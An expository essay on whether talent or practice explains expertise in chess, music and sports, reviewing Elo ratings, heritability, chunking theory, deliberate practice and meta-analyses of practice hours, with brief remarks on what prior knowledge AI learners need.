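# Talent or practice in games: what human skill rests on, and what that implies for AI

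## Three questions behind "talent or practice", and how they are measured

People have long argued over whether talent or practice makes a great player of chess, Go, video games or sports. Some hold that inherited ability limits how far a player can go, while others hold that the long training every champion has done explains nearly everything. Psychologists have studied the question mostly through chess, because it has many serious players and a rating scale that runs from novice to world champion. In the last ten years computer scientists have joined the debate, because their programs now learn the same games and they must decide how much knowledge to give a program in advance.

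In June 2014 Magnus Carlsen of Norway, then world chess champion, was rated 2881, and Sergey Karjakin of Russia was rated 2771. Both had learned chess at five. Gobet and Ereku (2014), in *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, counted 18 years of practice for Carlsen and 19 for Karjakin, and took the rating gap as a sign of Carlsen's talent. They assume that everyone at the top trains with extreme dedication and the best methods available, so that years of practice can stand in for hours. But nobody logged what either player did in those years, so a defender of practice can reject the assumption. Early promise does not settle the question either, since Karjakin became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 12 and Carlsen at 13.

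For less famous players, practice has been recorded in hours rather than years. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked 104 players in Buenos Aires how many hours a week they had studied and played at each age. One had reached master level after 3,016 hours and another after 23,608, while some had put in more than 25,000 hours without reaching it. The players were estimating from memory, so the figures are rough, but memory errors are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

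### What a chess rating measures

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, which a chess federation computes from a player's results against rated opponents. Masters start at 2200, and grandmasters usually stand above 2500. The zero point is arbitrary, and only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

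where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Carlsen's lead over Karjakin was 110 points. Ten to the power of −110/400 is about 0.53, and 1/1.53 is about 0.65, so over a hundred games Carlsen should collect some 65 points. Part of that would come from draws, which is why 0.65 is not Carlsen's chance of winning a game. FIDE, the international chess federation, looks expected scores up in a table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation. In the current regulations of FIDE (2023), a lead of 200 points corresponds to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.92; the formula gives 0.76 and 0.91.

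After each game, the federation adjusts a player's rating by K × (score − expected score), where K is 10 for players who have reached 2400. A draw with Karjakin would have lowered Carlsen's rating by 1.5 points, and a loss by 6.5. Ratings are a good measure for studies of skill because they depend only on results, not on how a player became strong.

### One dispute, three questions

The modern argument goes back to Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* of 1869. Galton found that eminence in science, music and literature tends to run in families, and concluded that social obstacles could not hold back men of high ability (recounted in Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016). The behaviourist John Watson argued the opposite in 1924, attributing all skill to the environment. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours on the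 game, but they left room for genetic differences. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues went further in 1993, proposing that accumulated practice largely accounts for differences in final performance.

All of these writers were asking why some people become better than others. That question is easily confused with two others: what every human being brings to a game before the first move, and what any learner, human or machine, must start with in order to learn at all. For instance, someone might take evidence that hard work separates masters from amateurs as evidence that the mind starts out empty. That inference fails, for reasons that depend on how researchers measure each thing.

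### Measuring why some players become better than others

The most common method is to ask players how much they have practised and compare their answers with their ratings. But practice varies in kind. Deliberate practice is designed to improve performance, with clear goals, feedback and, under the strict definition, a teacher's guidance. Going through lost games with a coach to find a recurring mistake is deliberate practice, while playing fast games online for fun is not.

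Researchers then report the share of the variance in ratings that practice explains. Variance measures how spread out a group's ratings are, and is the average squared distance from the group's mean. The share explained by practice is the part that goes with differences in hours practiced. It equals the square of the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. If hours and ratings correlate at 0.51, hours explain 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26, or 26%, of the variance.

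Whether 26% is a lot depends on whether one wants to compare average ratings or predict one player's rating. The Buenos Aires ratings had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 221 points. If hours and ratings correlated at 0.51 in such a group, a player one standard deviation above average in hours would tend to be rated 113 points (0.51 × 221) above average, slightly more than the gap between Carlsen and Karjakin. But the ratings of players with identical hours would still vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 190 points (221 × √(1 − 0.26)), so knowing a stranger's hours would only slightly improve a guess at their rating.

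None of this applies to any one person. It makes no sense to say that practice supplied 26% of Carlsen's skill, since without practice he would have had none. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, distinguish improvement within a person from differences between people. In their example of improvement, a college student went from repeating back 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. The training clearly caused the improvement, but we can't infer from it whether another student would have reached 40 or 120 in the same time. In principle, every player could get stronger with every hour of practice while the players with the most hours were the weakest, because the slow learners had to practice longest.

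The percentage of variation that practice explains also depends on the group studied. Among the eleven highest-rated players of June 2014, Gobet and Ereku found a correlation of −0.21 between years of practice and rating, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. All eleven had at least 16 years of practice. When everyone in a group has practiced that long, practice cannot explain much of the difference between them, however much it helped them reach that level.

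The unexplained remainder does not measure talent either. Campitelli and Gobet note in *The Role of Practice in Chess* that it could also reflect measurement error, the quality of coaching and the age at which a player began, among other things. Researchers who know how reliable each measure is, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, can correct for measurement error by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, Chang and Lane (2018) used reliabilities of 0.80 for reported hours and 0.91 for ratings, which raised the share that solitary study explained in Buenos Aires from 18% to 24%. Some of the explained share may also come from skill leading to more practice, since good players may practise more because winning is pleasant.

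The definition of practice changes the figure more than the correction does. In the same Buenos Aires data, hours of solitary study explain 18% of the variance in ratings, hours with other players (tournament games included) explain 29%, and the two together explain 32%. The definition has an even larger effect when many studies are pooled. Hambrick and colleagues reviewed more than 25 years of Ericsson's writings and found that he sometimes required a teacher for deliberate practice and sometimes treated one as optional. Using the broader definition, they had pooled 88 studies, from games to the professions, and found that practice explained 14% of the variance. Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88, saying they violated the criteria. A later pooling by Ericsson and Harwell, under narrower criteria, gave more than 50%, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice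 have not changed*, a reply to two of the critics. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the higher one includes a correction for measurement error.

### Measuring what every human brings

Suppose researchers knew exactly why some chess players outrank others. They could still be ignorant of what all the players have in common, and the clearest way to see this is through heritability. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences between them. If genetic and environmental influences simply add up,

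heritability = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance)

and researchers estimate it mainly by comparing relatives, above all twins.

A trait can be due entirely to genes and still have almost no heritability if everyone shares it. Hands, for example, develop under genetic control, but nearly everyone has two. Most people with fewer lost a hand to accident or illness, or had a developmental problem they did not inherit. Almost all of the small variation in the number of hands therefore comes from the environment, so the trait's heritability is close to zero.

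High heritability of chess skill would not mean that any chess knowledge is inherited, since everyone has to learn how a bishop moves. Heritability also changes with circumstances. If a population's genetic variance in some skill is 40 units and its environmental variance is 60, heritability is 40%. If more equal coaching then reduces environmental variance to 30, heritability rises to 40/70, or 57%, although nobody's genes have changed.

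All chess beginners expect a bishop to stay where someone put it and to be the same bishop after it moves, and they assume their opponent is trying to win. Because every player has these expectations, they cannot correlate with rating, and no survey of practice hours could detect them, even if the game would be unlearnable without them. To study them, researchers have to look at infants, or take the expectations away and see how play changes.

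Discussing whether people are born with such expectations requires two terms. Innate means acquired independently of learning, the sense Marcus (2018) chooses in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* from more than two dozen in use. This differs from being present at birth, because a beard grows years later without any learning, and a newborn may have learned something in the womb. Prior knowledge, or a prior, is whatever a learner already knows or assumes when starting a task, whether innate or learned earlier. An adult who expects to be able to climb a ladder in an unfamiliar video game is using prior knowledge, even though nobody is born knowing about ladders.

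The word "talent" blurs this distinction. Chang and Lane define natural ability as the ability to profit from experience in a particular field. They allow that it may come from genes, early experience or both, so a player can have natural ability that is not innate.

### What any learner must start with

No learner, human or machine, can start from nothing. Someone who has never seen chess might watch one bishop go from c1 to f4 and another from f1 to b5. They could infer that bishops move along diagonals, or that bishops leave the first row and land on the fourth or fifth. Both rules fit the two moves, as do countless others. To predict the next bishop move, the learner must already lean towards some kinds of rule over others, and that leaning is called a prior. Marcus cites a mathematical result to the same effect, David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning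 method is best for every problem, so each one suits some problems at the expense of others.

How much a learner needs beyond this bare minimum is an open question, and evidence about people can settle only part of it. If infants have innate expectations about objects, that shows what one very successful learner starts with, but another learner might do without them and make up the difference with more experience. Researchers can test this by training machines, and three training methods come up repeatedly.

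Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely.

In self-play, a program learns from games against itself, so it needs no human opponents or records of human games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, though Marcus points out that its programmers had supplied the rules and the structure of the board.

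Pretraining is training a model on a large body of general data, mostly made by humans, before using it on a particular task. A language model whose training text included chess books starts its first game with a lot of prior knowledge. People had to learn that knowledge first, but no programmer wrote it into the model.

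## Theories of how expert skill is built

Chess players have to learn nearly everything they know about the game, and theories of expertise differ over what limits that learning. Much of the debate starts from experiments that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began publishing in the 1940s. He compared how masters and weaker players choose a move and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. However, the weaker players spent much of their time on bad moves, while the masters spent theirs on good ones. The groups differed far more clearly in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position for about five seconds, his masters and grandmasters could put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on an empty board, while players below master level did much worse.

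### The recall experiment

An exceptional general memory could produce the same result. To check this, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They used real positions and random ones, made by scattering the pieces of a real position over the board. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, rebuilt it from memory on a second board, and then looked again as many times as needed to make the copy perfect.

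On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after the first look, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. The master's score was below de Groot's figures, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, the master got 81% right, the club player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised the games behind four of the nine but recalled those positions only slightly better than the others (83% against 79%), so remembering particular games does not explain the master's advantage.

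On random boards, all three players recalled fewer pieces than the beginner had on real ones, and the master's lead disappeared. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later estimated the averages from the published graph at 2.0 pieces for the master, 2.5 for the club player and 3.0 for the beginner. For decades, textbooks repeated the conclusion that experts lose their whole advantage when the material makes no sense.

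The 1973 study's conclusion that skill doesn't help on random boards was slightly too strong. Each of its three players saw only two random middle-game boards in the memory test, too few to reveal a small advantage. Gobet and Simon collected 13 such experiments, and the strongest group beat the weakest in all but the 1973 study. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would win 12 or more of the 13 only about once in 600 tries. The advantage is small, since an extra 400 rating points helps a player remember about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

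### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon explained the results by supposing that a master's short-term memory holds no more items than anyone else's, but that each item stands for more pieces. Over years of play, a player stores familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, in long-term memory. A typical chunk is a castled king with the pawns in front of it. When the player looks at a new position, recognising a chunk and putting a label for it into short-term memory takes about two seconds. To rebuild the position, the player uses each label to retrieve the whole chunk, recalling its pieces within fractions of a second of each other. Someone who holds five labels, each standing for four or five pieces, can put back 20 or more. A beginner's labels stand for only a piece or two each, so five of them restore 5 to 10 pieces.

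Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying positions that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, and they tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour. Pieces placed after separate glances were related in these ways little more often than chance would predict. The researchers found almost the same pattern when they divided the recalled positions wherever a player had paused for more than two seconds. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour.

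If short-term memory has the same capacity in everyone, as chunking theory assumes, players of all strengths should recall the same number of chunks and differ only in chunk size. The master's first chunk on a middle-game board was larger than the beginner's, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.4, but the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3, contrary to the prediction.

Gobet and Simon's template theory, also from 1996, accounts for this. A template is a large stored pattern with a fixed core and slots, which the player fills with details of the position. In an example from *The Science of Chess Patterns*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the core is the pawn structure of the King's Indian Defence, a common opening, and smaller chunks go into the slots. One label in short-term memory then covers far more of the board than a fixed chunk could. Templates can also carry links to plans,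 so a player who recognises the structure already has a few sensible moves in mind, which would explain de Groot's finding about search.

Stronger players' small advantage on random boards fits the same theory, because a player who knows more patterns will more often find a familiar one by chance. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, recall of random boards rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks the program had learned from real games. They also ruled out better guessing as the explanation, because masters in their experiments put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, although that difference was not statistically significant. The number of patterns a master needs is less certain. *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*, by Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira, traces the often-repeated figure of about 50,000 to a 1973 simulation by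 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin. That figure is inferred from a program's performance, and nobody has counted the chunks a player knows.

Chess players seem to start learning patterns early in their training. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports an experiment by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues on 51 university students with six to 24 months of basic chess training. The students saw 20 real and 20 random positions for five seconds each and rebuilt them. They recalled more pieces from the real positions, and their accuracy on those explained 35% of the variance in their ratings, which were estimated from a ten-puzzle test. Students with better visual working memory, the ability to hold and rearrange images in the mind for a few seconds, also tended to have higher ratings, but working memory explained no significant further variance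 once the researchers accounted for recall of real positions. With only 51 students, the study can't rule out a modest effect of working memory. It also doesn't show whether the better students knew more patterns because they had studied longer or because they learned faster.

### The theory of deliberate practice

Chunking theory describes what experts have learned but doesn't explain why some people learn so much more than others. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) argued that experts learn more because they have done more deliberate practice. They studied violinists and pianists themselves, but based most of their argument on older research in many fields.

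Ericsson and colleagues' theory of expert skill is partly a reply to Galton, who thought that a person's gains from training shrink until they reach a limit set by heredity. They argue that people who have stopped improving have usually stopped well short of any such limit. Experienced telegraph operators became much faster once a promotion depended on it. In one study, typesetters with about ten years in the trade raised their output by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus. The winning speed at the world typing championship also rose, from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923.

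The dispute is over whether everyone would end up at the same level, and these gains don't settle it. Ericsson and colleagues later argued that records rise too quickly for genetic change to be the cause, and that genes must therefore matter little. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, reply that average height also rose sharply in Western countries during the last century, although differences in height between people remain highly heritable.

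The case for practice also rests on how long mastery takes. Simon and Chase had observed that nobody became a grandmaster without about a decade of intense preparation, and Ericsson and colleagues found similar periods in music and other fields. They knew of few exceptions, among them the chess players Bobby Fischer and Salo Flohr, who were only a year short. If talent allowed a quick route to the top, they reasoned, more people should have taken it. Later players have been faster. Karjakin became a grandmaster about seven years after learning the game, and Carlsen after about eight. These cases count against a ten-year minimum, but they don't settle whether talent or better training shortened the time.

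Ericsson and colleagues conclude that ability helps beginners and then loses its importance. They cite a review in which aptitude tests correlated at about 0.3 with performance straight after job training and at only about 0.2 with later performance on the job. The drop is small, though, and employers tend to hire people who already score well, which weakens both correlations. Ericsson and colleagues themselves report that cognitive ability correlated at 0.5 with early job performance after another team corrected for this selection and for measurement error.

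The proposed reason for the decline is that experts find ways around their basic limits. Ericsson and Charness's *Expert Performance* makes this claim about working memory. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits, for instance, knew a lot about running, so he heard the digits as race times, grouped the times, and then grouped those groups. Ullén and colleagues point out that his memory for letters hardly improved. He had built a skill for handling digits, much as a chess master builds one for chess positions, without improving his general memory.

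The theory allows genes some influence. Ericsson and colleagues accept that height and build matter in some sports, and they think people may inherit different levels of activity and emotionality, which could make some of them more willing to practise. But they deny that inherited ability limits what healthy people can achieve with enough practice. They also expect differences in practice to separate performers even at the very top, so their theory claims more than the common-sense view that hard work is necessary.

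Testing that denial is difficult. Ullén and colleagues complain that Ericsson has sometimes asked critics to show that something other than practice limits the level a person could ever reach, which would require observing how people would have performed had they lived differently. They propose a test that researchers can carry out, in which deliberate practice should explain most of the variance in performance after a correction for measurement error. According to Meireles and colleagues, Ericsson objected to earlier tests of this kind because a total of hours ignores the spacing of sessions, the quality of feedback and the design of the exercises. That criticism is fair, but unless researchers define good practice before they see the results, anyone can explain away a weak correlation by saying that people did the wrong kind of practice.

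### Ackerman: abilities that matter at different stages

Learner drivers have to think about every gear change, but with experience they can change gear while holding a conversation. The American psychologist Phillip Ackerman developed a theory of which abilities matter most at each stage of this shift. When a task is new, people have to work out what to do and remember the instructions, so those with stronger general reasoning ability learn faster. As they learn to combine the steps, it becomes more important to notice and respond to familiar signals quickly. Once the skill is automatic, performance depends mostly on quick and accurate movement.

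This sequence applies only to consistent tasks, in which the same situation always calls for the same response. Typing is one, because a given letter always needs the same key, and Ullén and colleagues cite a study of expert typists that found no effect of cognitive ability. People can never perform a task entirely by habit if it keeps presenting new situations, so Ackerman expects reasoning ability to still matter in such tasks. In 1987 Ackerman reanalysed several classic training experiments and found support for this. Later experiments with complex, unpredictable tasks found that the correlation between intelligence and performance persisted, and sometimes grew, over several hours of training. However, results from a few hours in a laboratory are weak evidence about what happens over ten years of chess.

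Chess has elements of both kinds. A master recognises a pawn chain without effort, but most games eventually reach a position neither player has seen before. If Ackerman is right, intelligence should still matter among strong players, though less where pattern recognition can replace calculation.

### The multifactorial model

Ullén and colleagues agree with Ericsson that deliberate practice improves performance and that experts gain specialised skills, with little benefit to their general abilities. In their multifactorial gene–environment interaction model, practice is one of several causes of skill, and genes can affect skill in more than one way.

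Genes can influence traits that help directly, however much a person practises. Intelligence may be such a trait in chess, and hand size in piano playing. Genes can also influence how much people practise, through personality. In one study, musicians' practice correlated at 0.31 with openness to experience and at 0.46 with how readily they became absorbed in music. Children preparing for a spelling competition practised more if they scored high on persistence (a correlation of 0.30). Genes may also influence how much a person gains from each hour of practice, for example if more intelligent players find their own mistakes more easily.

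If the same genes make a child both enjoy chess and learn it easily, the children who practise most will also tend to play best, even if their extra practice adds little. A strong correlation between hours of practice and skill would therefore not prove the deliberate practice theory. Evidence that skill is heritable would not disprove it either, since genes might affect skill only by making some people more willing to practise.

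A better test is whether heritability rises or falls as people gain experience. Suppose everyone practises the same amount, but for genetic reasons half the players gain 0.10 rating points an hour and the other half 0.06. After 1,000 hours the two halves are 40 points apart, so the genetic variance is 20² = 400. After 5,000 hours they are 200 points apart, and the genetic variance is 100² = 10,000. If differences in coaching and other circumstances contribute a constant variance of 10,000, heritability rises from 400/10,400, or about 4%, to 10,000/20,000, or 50%. Suppose instead that talented beginners start 200 points ahead and practice shrinks their lead to 40. Heritability then falls from 50% to 4%. Ullén and colleagues read the deliberate practice theory as implying a fall, but they expect that heritability may rise, citing preliminary twin data on musicians.

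The multifactorial model can fit almost any set of correlations, because it includes abilities, personality, motivation, physique, practice, and the interactions between them, and allows their importance to vary by field. Evidence against the deliberate practice theory therefore supports it only loosely. Its claims become testable when researchers name the field and the trait in advance.

### What each theory predicts

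Chunking theory doesn't predict an answer to any of the questions below, because a large store of patterns could come from long practice, quick learning or both. The other accounts differ as follows.

| Question | Deliberate practice theory | Ackerman's account | Multifactorial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heritability of skill fall or rise with practice? | It falls | No direct prediction | It may rise |
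| Does the link between ability and skill vanish among experts? | Yes, apart from height and build in some sports | Reasoning ability stops mattering in tasks that become automatic, but not in those that keep presenting new problems | No, at least in fields such as chess that involve complex, new problems |
| Can hours of practice account for most of the differences between people? | Yes, if the hours are truly deliberate practice | No direct prediction | No, though practice may be the largest single factor |

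## Surveys of how many hours players have practised

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer first tested their theory in the 1993 paper by asking musicians how much they had practised. They chose music because its teachers have had centuries to work out effective training. Other researchers then asked chess players and athletes similar questions.

### Violinists in Berlin and Cleveland

Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin named violin students who might become international soloists, and ten of those students took part. Ericsson and his colleagues added ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower entry standards and mostly trained future teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. The researchers multiplied each estimate by the weeks in a year and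 added up the results to age 18, before the academy's demands could affect the total.

The best students averaged 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. By age 20 the best group's average had passed 10,000, and in 2008 the writer Malcolm Gladwell based his "10,000-hour rule" on that figure. But 10,000 was an average for one group at one age, and its members differed widely. In 2014 Ericsson reported a 95% interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours around the best group's average at age 18, so some of the best students had almost certainly practised less than some of the good ones.

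The interviews could also have been biased. The 1993 paper gives no indication that the interviewers were unaware of each student's group, and they explained the purpose of the study before they began. Students may remember more hours if they know that a study is about practice and that their professors rate them highly. When the researchers compared the best students with the good ones, they also calculated as if the third group were still in the comparison, which made it slightly easier for a difference to count as significant.

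To deal with these problems, *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists at two affiliated schools in Cleveland. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study or that there were groups. Macnamara and Maitra registered their analyses before looking at the data.

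| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 (10 per group) | Cleveland, 2019 (13 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Best students | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good students | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished students | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The less accomplished students had again practised least. But the best students in Cleveland averaged fewer hours than the good ones, and most of the best had practised less than the good group's average. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant. Totals among the good students ranged from 3,120 to 21,268 hours, and with such a spread, 13 people per group are too few to show whether the best students in general practise less than good ones, about the same amount or slightly more.

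Practice explained 26% of the variance in Cleveland and 48% in Berlin. The Berlin figure comes from merging the top two groups and comparing them with the third, while the Cleveland figure keeps all three apart. This difference in method can't explain the drop, because splitting a group in two never lowers the share explained. The Berlin figure may be higher because of biased answers or chance in a small sample. Practice may also matter less at higher levels, which would lower the Cleveland figure because the students there seem to have been more advanced. They had successfully entered 8.4 competitions on average, compared with 1.2 in Berlin.

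Both teams also checked the students' estimates against a diary that each student kept for a week. Students in both cities had overestimated their current practice, by similar amounts in every group, so the error shouldn't distort comparisons between groups. However, a diary kept at 21 can't show how accurately a student remembers how much they practised at eight.

### Hours and starting age in chess

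Chess ratings allow a finer comparison than three groups of violinists. Gobet and Campitelli used old rating lists to find when 34 of their Argentine players had first reached master level, and added up each player's hours to that date. The average was 11,053 hours, close to the lower end of Simon and Chase's estimate of 10,000 to 50,000. The slowest master needed about eight times as many hours as the fastest. Mixing different kinds of practice does not explain this gap, because the gap for solitary study alone was 22-fold, from 728 hours to 16,120. Campitelli, a rated player without a title, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice* that many people had practised much less than he had and reached much higher levels.

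Gobet and Campitelli also worked out how ratings rose with practice and coaching. Their best equation explained 36% of the variance:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

According to this equation, a player without a coach has a rating of 1675 after 1,000 hours and 1918 after 10,000, so the last 9,000 hours add only 243 points. Having had a coach is associated with 168 more points, the same gain as multiplying the hours by nearly five. But coaches may prefer promising pupils, so the coaching itself may not account for all 168 points.

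Players who started young did better. About one in four of those who took up chess seriously by age 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Ericsson and his colleagues would explain this by early starters having more time to accumulate hours. But even when Gobet and Campitelli held total hours constant, the age at which players became serious correlated with rating at −0.40. The correlation weakened to −0.23 when they dropped the four players who had become serious after 30. Gobet and Campitelli suggest that young brains adapt more easily, or that children pay more attention to concrete patterns than adults do.

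Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, tested the effect of starting age in a larger sample. They reanalysed interviews with 377 players that Neil Charness and colleagues had published in 2005, and compared the answers with each player's highest rating. After they allowed for experience, starting age had a standardised effect of −0.15. The standard deviation was 267 points for peak rating and 8.6 years for starting age, so a player who became serious about nine years later than another with equal experience would tend to peak about 40 points lower. This modest difference may reflect something other than age, because children who start early often have parents who play, and the interviews did not count lessons from parents as instruction.

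Researchers can hold practice hours constant only as accurately as they measure them. If the totals are partly wrong, some of the effect of practice remains and can look like an effect of starting age, because early starters have usually practised more. Burgoyne and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several measures of experience into two factors, one for study hours, tournament hours and the number of chess books owned, and the other for private and group lessons. Together with starting age, the two factors explained 63% of the variance in peak rating. This is much higher than other estimates, partly because their method removes random measurement error and partly because the estimate includes more than practice. Owning many chess books, for instance, may be a result of success as well as a cause. Hours of serious study alone correlated with peak rating at 0.58, which corresponds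 to 34% of the variance.

### Pooling the surveys

A survey of a few hundred players in one country can give a misleading figure by chance. To reduce that risk, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, searched more than 9,000 records for studies that measured both accumulated practice and performance. They found 88 such studies, containing 157 correlations from 11,135 people, and averaged the correlations within each field.

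| Field | Correlations | People | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | 0.05 | under 1% |

Practice explained an average of 12% of the variance in performance across all fields in the original article, though later papers quote 14%. Neither average is a good guide to games, because half of the people were in the education studies, where practice often meant hours of study for a course. In games, practice left nearly three-quarters of the variance unexplained before any correction for measurement error.

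The results also depended on how the studies counted hours. Practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, 12% in studies that used questionnaires and only 5% in studies that kept a log as people practised. Macnamara and colleagues suggested that more accurate measurement might weaken the link further. The comparison is indirect, since the studies with logs may also have covered different activities and shorter periods. A more direct test would log practice among players of a single game, as a study of Chess.com users did.

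*The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) combined 63 correlations from 2,765 athletes. Practice again explained 18% of the variance in performance. It explained 19% among adults who competed at state level or below, but 1% among elite athletes, from national level up to Olympic champions. In one of the elite studies, Olympic gold medallists in field hockey had practised for 3,556 hours on average, while players from the top four national divisions without international success had practised for 4,118.

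The elite figure is uncertain because it comes from six correlations covering 228 athletes. The average correlation was 0.11, but the margin of error includes a true correlation of about 0.4, which would make practice roughly as important for elite athletes as it is at lower levels. Macnamara and colleagues also excluded a study of rhythmic gymnasts because its correlation came out at 1.15, which is impossible. Including it would have raised the elite figure to 8%, still not significantly different from zero.

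The weak correlation among elite athletes counts against the 1993 claim that practice separates even elite performers, since the hockey players' practice still varied by about a thousand hours around their averages. As with the eleven top chess players, it doesn't show that the athletes could have practised less.

The sports data did not show the advantage of starting young that the chess surveys had found. In 24 comparisons, the more skilled athletes had started about six weeks later than the less skilled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children who start later are bigger and stronger, which may make up for the lost years in many sports but would not help in chess.

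### Correcting for unreliable answers

Random mistakes in recalled hours make the link between practice and skill look weaker than it is. Researchers can estimate how reliable the answers are by asking players twice. If players who reported the most hours in January also report the most in June, reliability is close to 1.

In 2014, Macnamara and colleagues corrected for random measurement error using several assumed reliabilities, including 0.8 for both hours and performance. For games, this means dividing the observed correlation of 0.51 by the square root of 0.8 × 0.8, which is 0.8, to get about 0.64. Squared, this means practice explains 41% of the variance that remains after removing random error, up from 26% before the correction. The same correction raises music from 21% to 33% and sports from 18% to 28%.

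It is reasonable to assume a reliability of 0.8 for reported hours. Macnamara and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.8 or higher for recalled practice in music and sports, and 0.91 for chess ratings. Practice would explain more than half of the variance in games only if the product of the two reliabilities were below 0.52. With ratings at 0.91, the reliability of reported hours would have to be below 0.57, so players would have to remember their practice considerably less accurately than the usual estimates suggest.

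The correction accounts only for random errors. Someone who reports double their true hours every time a researcher asks gives perfectly reliable but wrong answers. If strong players exaggerate their practice more than weak players do, the observed correlation is already too high, and dividing it by 0.8 increases the error.

### The dispute over what counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson (2016) objected to the pooled analyses for a different reason. He argued in *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* that adding up all of a person's hours treats every activity as equally useful. In one study of athletes, correlations with performance ranged from −0.51 to 0.62 across activities that included organised training, weight training and watching games on television. By his account, Macnamara and colleagues averaged all of these and entered 0.17 in their analysis. He pointed instead to individual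 training led by a coach, for which he gave correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 from two studies. The 0.92 came from the study of gymnasts for which Macnamara and colleagues had calculated a correlation of 1.15.

Some of this criticism can be checked against the sports data. The share explained was 17% without the studies that had counted play or competition as practice, 22% for solitary practice, and 20% where researchers had measured performance with an objective score rather than a coach's opinion. These are all close to the original 18%, so crude measures of these kinds do not explain why the figure is so low. But none of these checks measures the quality of practice, and two athletes can practise alone for the same number of hours and learn very different amounts.

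Ericsson's strict definition of deliberate practice, which requires a teacher, comes from music. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, explain that teachers at music academies set goals and methods for their students' work between lessons, and that the 1993 paper called this solitary work deliberate practice. Macnamara and Maitra reply that the 1993 interviewers simply asked about solitary practice, and that no study they could find had counted only exercises designed by a teacher. They accuse Ericsson of changing the definition to suit the argument. In a study of Scrabble players, Ericsson and two colleagues had described the players' study activities as those that best fitted the theory of deliberate practice. When he argued against the 2014 analysis, he rejected the same study for violating the original definition.

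In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson denied any change and said that the broad definition had let in activities such as attending lectures. He was right about education. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) point out in *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* that eight of the pooled correlations came from a study that asked university students how many hours a week they spent on self-study. One of the chess studies also asked only about weekly study hours, and its author expressly made no claims about deliberate practice. But the accusation of inconsistency is also fair, because Ericsson had written in 1998 that performers could design deliberate practice themselves.

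To test whether the teacher makes a difference, Macnamara and Maitra also asked the Cleveland violinists how many hours they had spent on exercises designed by a teacher. Those hours explained 23% of the variance in skill, slightly less than the 26% for practice alone. The students also rated teacher-designed practice as slightly less useful, at 9.4 out of 10 against 9.9. So the strict definition, which counts only teacher-designed practice, did not strengthen the link with skill. But all of these students had expert teachers and could apply what they had learned in lessons when practising alone. A player without such teaching might gain far less from practising alone.

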